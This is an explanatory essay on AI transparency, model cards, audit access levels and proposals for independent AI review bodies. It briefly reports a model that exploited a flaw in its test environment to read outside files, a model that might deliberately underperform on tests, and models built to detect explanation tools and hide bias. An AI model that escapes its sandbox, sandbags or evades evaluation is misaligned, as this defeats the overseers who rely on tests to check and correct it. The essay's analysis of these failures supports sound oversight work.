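# Transparency and Independent Review of AI Models: What Disclosure Achieves and When It Puts People at Risk

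## What can be disclosed about an AI model, and to whom

An AI model is a computer program that developers train on a large body of examples instead of writing it rule by rule. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples. The result may be a chatbot, a face-recognition tool or a formula for deciding who gets credit. People who only use a model or are affected by it can seldom tell what data went into it, how often it fails and for whom. The developer knows at least part of this. Disclosure means making such information available to everyone or to a few chosen people. In an independent review, people who neither built the model nor answer to its builders examine it.

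Suppose a bank trains a model on the records of its past borrowers, including their income, debts, years in the current job, missed payments and whether they repaid. The model estimates each new applicant's chance of default, and the bank refuses anyone above a cutoff of, say, 10%. The simplest design has one weight for each input. The model multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability, so anyone who has the weights and the cutoff can work out a decision with a pocket calculator. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can work out its behaviour from them in this way.

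### What there is to disclose

The bank could start by saying that the model estimates default on personal loans and that nobody should use it for mortgages or to screen job applicants. Developers train a model towards a measurable target, which may not match the stated purpose. A model trained to predict profit per customer, for example, might favour people who run up late fees. For *AI Transparency in Practice*, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) asked people who build AI systems and work on making them transparent whether the target matched the goal. Eight of the 25 who answered thought that the target differed from the stated goal, or doubted that it was the right one. The sample is tiny, but the respondents were describing their own systems.

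The bank could publish a description of the training data, stating how many borrowers it includes, which years and regions it covers, and whether the borrowers agreed to this use. This would help readers judge whom the model fits. The bank could instead publish the records themselves, but that would expose the finances of everyone in them.

Test results can come as one overall figure or group by group. A fairness gap is the difference between two groups in a model's average prediction or approval rate. If the bank approves 60% of male applicants and 52% of female ones, the gap is eight percentage points. This does not prove unfair treatment, since the groups may differ in income or debt, but without the figure nobody can raise the question. Figures for one attribute at a time can also mislead. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a failed 1976 lawsuit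 against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people, but the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factories. To report figures by group, the bank has to know or guess its applicants' sex and ethnicity, and the paper leaves open whether datasets should always include such labels.

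Weights differ from other disclosures because anyone who has them has the model itself. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to copy. With a closed-weight model, outsiders can usually only send requests to the developer's servers.

An explanation of a single decision is much narrower. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that her debts were too high for her income. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky treat such explanations as only one part of transparency. An applicant may care just as much about who is responsible for the decision and how she can reach them.

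That leaves safeguards, which are measures against misuse such as the bank's checks for forged payslips, and incidents, which are times when something went wrong. The list could be much longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names more than thirty sources of information that a reviewer of a leading AI company might want, including board minutes and casual conversations with employees.

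### Who might receive it

Besides the public, a developer can disclose information to the users who operate a model, customers who buy it to build into their own products, regulators, auditors, vetted researchers, and the journalists and campaign groups who act as watchdogs. If the bank had bought its loan model from a software firm, it would be a customer and would depend on what the firm chose to disclose.

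The people who use a model are not always the people it affects. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) and later *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) separated these roles, each with its own loan example. The users of a loan model are the bank's employees, who enter the application and act on the score. The applicant is the decision subject, because the bank uses the output to make a decision about them. Past borrowers are data subjects, because the model was trained on their records. One person can fill several roles. A driver who uses a route-planning app is both user and decision subject, and she is also a data subject if the company trained the app on her phone's location data.

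Disclosure that helps one of these people can harm another. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her and what she could change. The lender worries that applicants who know too much will game the model by changing their inputs to get a better result without becoming a better risk. A past borrower gains nothing from the applicant's explanation, but he may want to know whether his record is in the training data and what deleting it would do. Tomsett and colleagues point out that deletion may change nothing at first, because a neural network keeps its weights until the developers retrain it. If the bank published sample records to show applicants how the model works, it would help them but harm him.

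A developer chooses separately what to disclose and to whom, so transparency can't be ranked on a single scale. If one bank publishes a long description of its model but lets no outsider test it, and another publishes nothing but opens every file to its regulator, it makes little sense to ask which is more transparent. Brundage and colleagues use "transparency" only for information that a company discloses to everyone, and they note that in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI the word also covers what companies tell regulators in private.

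Developers already split their audiences in this way. The AI company Anthropic published its August 2026 *Risk Report* with parts of the text removed. It also divides access to its models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

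For the loan model, the question of audience looks roughly like this:

| Fact | Applicant | Auditor | Competitor | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason for a refusal | Can correct an error, contest the decision or pay down debt | Learns little from one case, more from a large sample | Almost nothing | A hint about what to falsify |
| Approval rates by group | Possible grounds for a complaint | A starting point for tests of unfair treatment | Some idea of the bank's market | Almost nothing |
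| All weights and the cutoff | Can compute the outcome before applying | Can check the effect of every input | Can copy the model | Knows what to falsify and by how much |
| Past borrowers' records | Nothing, unless her own are among them | Can look for errors and missing groups | Valuable customer data | Material for identity theft |
| Fraud checks and their triggers | Very little | Can test whether they catch honest people | Ideas for its own checks | Knows how to avoid them |

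The auditor can use all of these facts. Approval rates by group also help applicants and are almost useless to a fraudster, so the risk of fraud is a good reason to hide the fraud checks but a poor reason to hide the approval rates. Whether to disclose the weights is harder to decide, because honest applicants and fraudsters would both use them to find out which numbers on an application would get a loan approved.

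### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Much of what developers publish is in a few standard documents. One is the datasheet, which describes a dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where even simple components come with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Their version is a list of questions for the dataset's creators, including why they collected the data, whether the people in it consented and can withdraw that consent, and whether someone could identify individuals from it, directly or in combination with other data. The creators answer these questions themselves, and Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

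Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card as a one- or two-page record of a trained model's intended uses, uses to avoid, test results by group, and caveats. They accepted that developers may be unable to provide details of the training data, and that companies may keep their training techniques to themselves. Their intended readers ranged from software developers and policymakers to the individuals whom a model affects, who might use a card to seek a remedy. It is doubtful that cards reach affected individuals, and *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays the concern that they suit practitioners and regulators better.

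A system card describes a whole product, which may combine several models with other software and human staff. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) at Meta proposed the format in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*. The company's first example covered the system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), Meta warned that too much detail could let malicious actors reverse-engineer a system.

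AI companies now use "system card" for the long report that they publish alongside a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Most of it covers tests of whether the model could help someone make a weapon, how it responds to harmful requests, and how well it writes code. It also describes an incident in which an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its closed test environment and read files outside it. One paragraph covers the sources of the training data, which Anthropic describes as "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models.

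### Who reviews a model, and what they can see

All these documents come from the developer, so anyone who wants a second opinion needs a reviewer. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classifies reviewers by their contractual relationship with the developer. In an internal or first-party review, the developer's staff examine the model. In a contracted or second-party review, the developer hires an outside firm. In a third-party review, the reviewers have no contract with the developer. An audit is a review that tests a model or its developer's practices against stated questions or criteria, and the paper uses the word for all three kinds. An audit is independent only if the people who carry it out do not answer to the developer. A review committee is a standing body of outsiders that examines models before or after release and gives advice or decisions.

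Writers use these terms inconsistently. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reserves "second party" for the developer's customer or a firm the customer hires, and counts any ostensibly independent body engaged for an audit as third-party. One of its examples is Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess the human-rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. Under the contract test, that was a second-party review. For any review called "third-party", it is worth finding out who chose the reviewer, who paid and who could have stopped publication.

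What a reviewer can find also depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes access in terms taken mostly from software testing. With black-box access, a reviewer can send inputs and see only the outputs. An auditor of the loan model could submit two invented applications that differ only in the postcode and compare the scores. With white-box access, a reviewer can also see the model's weights and the intermediate values it computes, and can train the model further to see what changes. If the loan model is of the simple kind, the auditor could then read the weight on the postcode directly.

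Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code, logs and internal reports. The auditor might discover from this material that loan officers used to refuse nearly everyone from one district, so the bank has no repayment records for it. Querying the model might reveal odd scores for that district but would not explain them.

Under the scheme of Casper and colleagues, reviewers need documents to check the data, even if they have the weights, and need access to the model to run tests, so these levels are not cumulative. Some arrangements are intermediate. Grey-box access gives reviewers a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each output. What Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access lets reviewers run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part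 of white-box access, but Casper and colleagues do not.

Reviewers further from the developer tend to get less access. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, write that the developer's own teams typically get white-box access, trusted outside auditors get grey-box access, regulators get either, and independent researchers, campaign groups and users get black-box access. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) likewise notes that internal auditors can see confidential files but doubts about their independence remain, while third parties may have to rely on public data.

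Auditors in other industries can be independent of the companies they audit and still see confidential information. Raji and colleagues compared audit schemes in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health care, and found that auditors in all of them had some way to get this information, such as a right to enter a facility and inspect its records. They also found that outside reviewers of AI products had struggled to get comparable access.

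## The case for publishing and the case for withholding

The case for publishing is that it lets outsiders check a developer's claims, contest decisions, embarrass a company that lags behind its rivals, and find security flaws before an attacker does. But the same information can help others attack the model, sue its developer or copy its methods, which is the case for withholding it. Some secrecy protects the people who use a model or appear in its data, while some protects only the company, and companies often give both reasons at once.

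### Disclosure and explanation

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) begin their case for disclosure in *Reclaiming transparency* with the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. The Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess benefit claims, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Some wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. When victims tried to challenge the system, officials told them they could not access the algorithm's inputs.

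Busuioc and colleagues distinguish disclosure from what they call communication. Disclosure lets outsiders see the original material, such as source code, training data or the minutes of a meeting. In communication, whoever holds the information describes it, and outsiders cannot compare the description with the original. Busuioc and colleagues accept that raw material is harder to read, but the holder has had fewer chances to make it look better.

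Busuioc and colleagues think that the fashion for "explainable AI" has replaced disclosure with communication. A common technique leaves the complex model closed and builds a second, simpler model that imitates its outputs and supplies the reasons for them. Suppose the bank in the loan example switched to a neural network and explained its refusals this way. The explanation might give an applicant's debts as the main reason although the network had relied on her postcode, because debts and postcode happened to produce similar scores. Busuioc and colleagues quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who points out that no such explanation can be completely faithful. If the simpler model matched the original in every case, the bank would not need the original. Two techniques can also give different main reasons for the same decision, and the company chooses which technique to use.

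Busuioc and colleagues found the same substitution in the EU's draft AI Act. The draft required developers of high-risk systems to make them "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use them, but largely let developers decide what was sufficient. A developer could comply by providing instructions for use and some statistics about outputs, without revealing anything about how the system worked. Regulators could demand the training data and, if they gave reasons, the source code, but they had to keep what they learned confidential. They would also have depended on developers to report faults, because people harmed by a system had no way to complain to regulators. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 lets people complain to these regulators and gives them a right to an explanation of certain decisions, which is the kind of remedy that Busuioc and colleagues distrust.

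Hardly anyone can understand source code, let alone a large network's weights, but Busuioc and colleagues argue that disclosure can still help the people affected, because journalists, academics and campaign groups with access to the model can raise the alarm for them. The paper's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was racially biased, and computer scientists have since tried to reconstruct it from the outside, but they cannot settle whether it is biased without the model itself.

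Besides access, Busuioc and colleagues want governments to buy only from suppliers who give up secrecy, and to choose models simple enough to understand wherever these work as well as opaque ones. They say this is already possible in criminal justice. The proposal suits benefit checks and loan scores, but it helps much less with large language models, because no model that simple can do the same work.

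The philosopher Joel Walmsley suggests contestability as a fallback for models that nobody understands, meaning that people can have the means to challenge an output even if no one can say how the system arrived at it. The Dutch parents could have done a great deal without the source code if they had been able to see the data held on them and appeal to an official with the authority to overrule the system.

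### Burt's transparency paradox

The lawyer Andrew Burt argued for caution in *The AI Transparency Paradox* (Harvard Business Review, 2019). He wrote that more information about an AI system can bring real benefits but also creates risks. People can manipulate explanations, extra information can make the system easier to attack, and disclosures can expose the company to lawsuits and regulators. Burt wanted companies to think about who sees the information they produce about AI risks and how they protect it, much as they think about the risks themselves, but he did not recommend silence.

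Computer scientists soon showed that the worry about explanations was justified. *Socially Responsible AI Algorithms* (2021) describes work by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation tools. Both tools alter an input many times and record how the output changes. Many of the altered inputs don't resemble anything a real person would submit, so a dishonest bank could build a model that recognises them. The model would discriminate against real applicants but produce unbiased outputs when the tool was testing it.

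The wrongdoer in this scenario is the model's owner, and withholding explanations would protect nobody from them. Busuioc and colleagues use the same line of research to argue for disclosure, because if the owner can manipulate the explanation, someone else has to see the model. On this point, Burt's evidence supports the case for disclosure better than it supports his own.

The argument about attackers is harder to turn into a case for publishing. Joshua Kroll and co-authors, quoted by Busuioc and colleagues, warn that disclosure could help tax cheats or terrorists game the systems that select people for audits and security checks. But Rudin argues that gaming a well-designed system does no harm. An applicant who pays off her overdraft to improve her credit score has become a better borrower. Nobody can change other inputs, such as a person's past record. Gaming mostly threatens systems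 that rely on poor proxies, such as water consumption as a sign of benefit fraud, and a government should replace such systems instead of hiding them.

Rudin's reply works for people who change their real circumstances, but a forged payslip raises the score without making the borrower any less risky. It is therefore a good reason to tell applicants which inputs matter, but a weaker reason to publish the exact cutoff.

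### Secrecy as a defence

Security engineers have argued about secrecy for longer than AI developers have. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy steals the system. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used." Modern encryption follows this rule by making the method public and keeping only the key secret.

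Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI developers can learn from this history. They concede that hiding a well-built system makes it harder to attack, because the attacker first has to work out what it does. But relying on secrecy is risky, because an attacker may find an unpublished flaw while the owner feels safe. Secrecy also keeps out people who would have reported the flaw and stops other designers from learning to avoid it.

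Much of the security industry now invites outsiders to look for flaws, and companies pay rewards for bug reports. The US standards agency NIST chooses new encryption methods through public competitions in which every entrant must describe its design in full. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the developer first and publishes after the developer has had time to fix it. Hall and colleagues say that companies used to respond to such reports with legal threats, and some still do. They see AI companies repeating this stage, with terms of service that forbid or discourage the tests outsiders would need to run.

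Their case study is anonymisation, the removal of identifying details from a dataset. In the 2000s companies and public bodies released supposedly anonymous records, including search histories from AOL and viewing histories from Netflix. Researchers then worked out who some of the people were. Organisations became more careful as a result, and the failures helped motivate mathematical definitions of privacy. Hall and colleagues rightly present this as a success for open research, since discussing the methods openly did good. But it is also an argument for withholding data, because publishing the records caused the harm and nobody could take them back.

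The comparison with software has other weak points. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Hall and colleagues cite, has noted that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws that are found. A software company can often repair a bug with a few lines of code and send the fix to its customers. Developers don't know how to remove many weaknesses of AI models so cleanly, and they cannot recall weights that people have already copied. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI is therefore closer to biosecurity, where vulnerabilities are also hard to fix.

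Hall and colleagues themselves name two further differences between security and AI. A security engineer can normally publish a design without the private data, but an AI model's behaviour depends on its training data, so a reviewer may need the data as well as the design. Publishing the measure that a model optimises can also make the model less useful, because people start to aim at the measure. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel to this second problem in security research. Their argument is therefore strong for safeguards and test methods, but much weaker for training data and the measures that models optimise.

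*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes that developers publish a system's design, governance, evaluation methods and general hazards. They would use only trusted channels to share the prompts that defeat its safeguards and the thresholds at which its filters act. The bank could then announce that it checks payslips for forgery without revealing which discrepancies set off an investigation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly finds that developers can publish general details of a model's risks without weakening security, especially when other models have already shown the same risks. The security argument therefore doesn't justify a developer's decision to publish nothing at all.

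### GPT-4 and trade secrets

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, with a long report on what it could do. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, the hardware and computing power used, how the dataset was built or the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was competition, and that OpenAI did not want rivals to reproduce its work quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason later, as models became more capable of harm.

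So on Sutskever's account, the secrecy mainly protected OpenAI. The safety argument has some merit, and IBM's *Data transparency risk for AI*, which uses GPT-4 as its example, also says that disclosure might make models easier to misuse. But model size and training methods are mostly useful to someone who can afford to train a similar model, and in 2023 that was far more likely to be a rival company or a government than a criminal. Secrecy also has a safety drawback. Critics in an article excerpted on downes.ca complained that OpenAI's secrecy made it harder for others to develop safeguards against systems like GPT-4.

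OpenAI promised to show further technical details to outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Such confidential review is an alternative to publishing the details or withholding them from everyone. The company has since become more open in one respect, publishing the weights of two models under the name gpt-oss in August 2025, but it did not release their training data.

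Competition is a respectable reason for secrecy because the law protects trade secrets, which are valuable partly because rivals don't have them and which their owners take care to hide. A company that publishes a trade secret loses that protection. The economic argument is that companies pay for expensive data and research because they expect to keep the advantage. If they had to give it away, they would invest less, and users would eventually get worse models. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), from IBM, lists trade secrets and the fear of copying among the reasons companies say little about their data. Even developers who publish weights cite competition. When a user asked the French company Mistral about the training data of one of its open-weight models, the developers declined, citing "the highly competitive nature of the field".

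Hall and colleagues answer that software companies once made the same objection to openness about security, and that the industry has survived the trend towards it. But companies that adopted public encryption methods often kept the rest of their products secret. Their history therefore supports publishing the parts on which safety depends, but it doesn't show that a company could publish everything and still recover its investment. Busuioc and colleagues argue that when a government uses a model to make decisions about its citizens, its duty to give reasons should outweigh the supplier's property rights. Neither reply is needed for a confidential review, because a trade secret remains one when a company shows it to someone who is bound to keep it.

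Competition can also push companies towards openness. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton hoped to use it when they began to score developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products. AI Snake Oil's *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023) introduced their index, which scores transparency on 100 items, including the wages of workers who prepare training data. According to Tech Policy Press, the average score rose from 37 to 58 between October 2023 and May 2024, and companies in the first edition gained 19 points on average. Companies still disclosed little about data and labour. The average then fell in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Public scores seem to have made companies more open for a while, mainly on subjects where they had little to lose by disclosing.

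### Lawsuits and candour

The remaining part of Burt's paradox is the fear of lawsuits, the reason for withholding that most plainly protects the company. If the bank published approval rates by group and they were very unequal, rejected applicants might sue, and for them that would be a benefit of disclosure.

Disclosure could still harm users indirectly. A bank that expects its own tests to turn up in court may decide not to run them, or may ask its lawyers to write up the results. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a more general argument, building on Onora O'Neill's lectures on trust. He argues that when experts have to justify themselves to the public, they hide their actual reasons and invent others that the public will accept. An engineer who has a bad feeling about a model, based on years of experience rather than any single test result, might leave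 it out of a memo that journalists will read.

This is one of the better arguments for withholding because it does not depend on anyone's profits. It applies to deliberations and professional judgement, but it does not justify a company hiding its error rates, because those are the same whoever reads them.

### Training data

The two sides are furthest apart on training data. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues collected what researchers, campaign groups, policymakers and commercial developers had written about disclosing it, and sorted the claims into four benefits and four risks. OwnYourAI's *Treading the Transparency Tightrope*, a summary of their paper, gives the share of sources that raised each one:

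| Claimed benefit | Share | Claimed risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity: outsiders can check the data for bias, privacy and safety problems | 47% | Safety: the data may expose private or harmful material | 39% |
| Accountability for unethical or illegal practices | 36% | Competitiveness: rivals may gain | 24% |
| Innovation by others who use the data | 34% | Scrutiny: lawsuits and damage to reputation | 18% |
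| Suitability: users can judge what a model is fit for | 9% | Contamination: test questions leak into training data and inflate scores | 5% |

Of the sources, 97% mentioned some benefit. These figures count how often people raise a point and are weak evidence of how much harm or good disclosure does. Contamination, for example, is mentioned least often, yet it can make a model's published test results worthless.

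Scheuerman and colleagues conclude that whether people call something a risk or a benefit depends on their position. Scrutiny and accountability, for example, are often the same event. If an illustrator finds her drawings in a published dataset and sues, her lawsuit holds the developer to account, which the developer experiences as harmful scrutiny. Withholding the dataset to avoid scrutiny protects the developer at her expense, and withholding it to stay competitive also protects the developer first. The safety risk falls instead on people whose private information is in the data, and contamination harms anyone who relies on the test scores.

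Separating the data from descriptions of the data, as Scheuerman and colleagues do, makes much of this disagreement easier to settle. They suggest that developers could give the data to a regulator's auditors, let people search it for their own information without releasing the data, and publish an account of how they removed illegal material. The California report adds that privacy is seldom a good objection, because most of what advocates want to know about foundation models contains no personal information. The exceptions are a company's internal training data and detailed records of how people use its products.

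Developers who publish their training data are currently at a disadvantage. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that anyone can search an open dataset for copyrighted or personal material, while it is harder to prove that a developer with closed data used any. Legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less, and some now release most of their data instead of all of it. Openness can also make a model worse, since the owners of high-quality private data are unlikely to let a developer publish it. Companies that disclose their data also draw criticism meant for companies that don't. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* notes that the Washington Post, unable to examine the data behind ChatGPT, analysed an open dataset called C4 instead. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, wants regulation to set a minimum level of disclosure for all developers.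 That would at least end the advantage of hiding what a competitor discloses, though a rule requiring developers to publish the data itself would bring back the privacy problem.

A single minimum standard for disclosure that served every reader would be hard to write. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), researchers asked people with different roles what they would want to know about a generative AI system in several situations. When little was at stake, all the groups prioritized an explanation, the sources and the system's confidence in its answer. In a health scenario, the share of ordinary users who chose information about the system's limits rose from 12% to 44%. The paper takes this as evidence against a uniform standard. It is also a reason to require companies to publish more when users could be harmed more, since a company's reasons for secrecy are no stronger when the question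 is medical.

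## The case for independent review bodies

Most reasons for keeping a model secret apply much less to a few outsiders who have promised confidentiality than to the public. A bank's fraud checks, for example, work just as well after an auditor has read them. So a developer can show the sensitive material to people whom the public has some reason to trust, and let them publish their conclusions. Supporters of this idea disagree about who the outsiders should be and what powers they need.

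### Where the idea came from

In *Beyond Innovation and Competition* (2010), the law professor Frank Pasquale called this arrangement "qualified transparency". He was writing about search engines and internet providers, whose secret methods determined which websites people found and how fast the pages loaded. One customer of the internet provider Comcast investigated for six weeks before concluding that the company seemed to be blocking file-sharing, apparently with fake data packets that looked as if the user had sent them. Few customers would go to such trouble. But Pasquale accepted that Google could not publish its ranking formula, because spammers would use it to push their clients up the results.

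He therefore proposed a council of lawyers, engineers and programmers to assist two US regulators, the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission. The council would look into complaints, start its own investigations and publish reports on suspect practices. To protect trade secrets, its experts might inspect them in a reading room over several days without taking anything away. The council would refer any complaint it could not settle to one of the regulators. The US advertising industry already had a complaints body that worked like this. It had no legal powers, but more than 95% of advertisers followed its recommendations, and it could refer the rest to the Federal Trade Commission. One referral ended in an $83 million judgment against a weight-loss company.

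Courts can also order companies to reveal secrets, but Pasquale thought them a poor substitute because a judge would have to learn the technology from scratch, and by then the company might have deleted the data. In one case, 18,000 electronic ballots in a congressional election recorded no vote. The voting machine manufacturer successfully invoked trade secrecy, and the litigation never established what had gone wrong.

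Paul de Laat, of the University of Groningen, reached a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2017), he began by assuming that everyone should see everything, including the training data, the model and how staff use its scores. He then asked which objections were strong enough to justify disclosing less. He found none for websites that rank hotels, because a hotel owner who learns that ratings for cleanliness count will clean the rooms, which benefits guests. Predictive models are different, because many rely on proxies that people can game, such as large gifts to charity as a sign of tax evasion.

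De Laat also worried that publication would leak private data and make companies lose their competitive edge, and that models using race or nationality as a predictor would stigmatise whole groups. Each objection led him to recommend that oversight bodies see everything and that people get explanations of the decisions that affect them, but that the public not see the rest. He would start with models that serve public purposes and put pressure on private companies later. He regarded closed-door review as a stopgap, and would open models to everyone once developers routinely build ones that people can understand and cannot easily manipulate.

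In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a national safety board for algorithms. According to Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars*, the board would review how programs work, investigate failures and inform the public. In his lecture slides, *Algorithmic Accountability* (2017), Shneiderman distinguished between oversight at the planning stage, continuous monitoring and analysis after a failure. He told Science Friday, in *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, that advance review could resemble the work of zoning boards, which examine plans before construction. His model for reviewing failures was the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and publishes its reports.

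But everyone notices a plane crash, while a loan model could wrongly refuse a thousand people without anyone noticing, because each of them sees only one refusal. A safety board would need a way to find out about such failures. Raji and colleagues suggest a national system for reporting incidents, like the database in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of side effects. They warn that complaints give a skewed picture. For instance, residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets.

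Raji and colleagues also object that lawmakers have relied too much on audits that companies run or pay for themselves. Internal reviewers tend to look at what worries regulators and customers. A firm that sells software to the police, for example, will give more weight to what officers want than to what residents do. But hiring an outsider does not solve the problem by itself. Raji and colleagues examined ten third-party audit schemes from other industries, and six let the audited company choose and pay the auditor. They think such an audit may be no different in practice from an internal one if the company also decides what the auditor may see and the result has few consequences.

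Raji and colleagues propose an oversight board modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises financial auditors in the US. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, which had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion while also paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting. A board for AI could set the scope of audits, vet auditors before they get access, and discipline those who break the rules. A regulator could choose the auditors or pay them from a common fund, and put summaries of their reports in a register. Raji and colleagues would also let journalists, law firms and campaign groups qualify as auditors, because academics may pick questions that are new to their field but matter little to the people affected.

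### Frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues apply many of these ideas to companies that build frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. In a frontier AI audit, outsiders with deep access to confidential information check a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with the relevant standards.

Public information is already too limited for this, and Brundage and colleagues expect it to become less useful. Companies may use their riskiest systems only internally or offer them only to selected customers, and they may publish less about dangers and safeguards to avoid helping criminals. As the systems become more complex, their outputs reveal less about how they work, and a model might even deliberately do badly on a test.

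The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can pass every test while the company stores its weights on a badly protected server. Besides testing models, they would interview staff and read records of how the company makes safety decisions.

Brundage and colleagues also propose a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", which would show readers how far an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the company. Suppose an auditor examines the bank's loan model. At the lower end of the scale, she might test the copy the bank gives her and take its word that this is the copy it uses. Further up, she would check more of the bank's statements herself and examine its whole process for making lending decisions. At the top, she would have to rule out that the bank had deceived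 her about anything important.

Level 1 matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. Level 2 requires more confidential information and a broader look at the company's risks, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, which means that no auditor can currently rule out having been fooled by a determined company.

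Each report would state the audit's scope, level, conclusions and reasoning. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text, and the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Because AI systems change quickly, a conclusion would lapse once its main assumptions no longer held. Automated monitoring would check for changes between the larger reviews.

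Brundage and colleagues want private firms and non-profits to do most of this work, because they doubt that governments alone have enough expertise or can move fast enough. Like Raji and colleagues, they would put a body similar to the PCAOB in charge of the auditors. They are less definite about who should pay, and call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which might gain business if such audits became common. This possible conflict of interest is a reason to settle who pays before the market grows, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

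Audits cost money, so careful companies could be at a disadvantage if careless ones skipped them. Brundage and colleagues accept that wide participation matters, and suggest encouraging it through government purchasing and insurance. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, want governments to require audits of the data, the model and its deployment. Auditors would follow established standards under public oversight.

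### Who appoints the reviewers, and what they can do

US proposals now differ widely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, mentions audits of particular uses, private organisations that certify models, a government body that approves systems before release, and outsiders who work inside AI companies. Some reviewers do not wait for any such scheme, and test products without an invitation. The main forms differ roughly as follows, although a law or contract can change most of the details:

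| Reviewer | Who appoints and pays | When they see the model | What they may see | Can they stop a release? | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing committee | Usually the public body or company it advises | Before use, during use or both | Whatever the organisation submits, unless the committee can demand more | Usually not, because it gives advice | Advice or minutes, if its rules allow |
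| Contracted auditor | The developer | On dates in the contract | What the contract allows | Not unless a law makes a pass compulsory | What the contract allows |
| Uninvited researchers | Nobody appoints them; universities, charities or newspapers pay | After release | What users or the public can see | No | Whatever they find, if they can bear the legal risk |
| Government institute | The government | Before or after release | What the developer agrees to or the law requires | Only if it has licensing powers | What the law and its agreements allow |
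| Evaluators inside the company | Depends on the scheme: a regulator, an outside organisation or the company | Potentially throughout development | Potentially internal models, records and staff | Only if the scheme gives them a veto | Depends on the scheme |

Uninvited researchers have the most freedom to choose their questions, but they usually start work after a model has begun to affect people. They can also face legal trouble. Raji and colleagues report that New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist order, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Outsiders' work has still led companies to recall or redesign products, and has prompted lawsuits and congressional hearings. The AI Now Institute credits such audits with spurring campaigns against harmful AI, and says the policies that followed have created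 business for professional auditors.

Contracted auditors can get more access, but only as much as the client allows. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. According to Raji and colleagues, ORCAA reviewed the documentation for one of the company's assessments but did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue managed the publicity and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the results.

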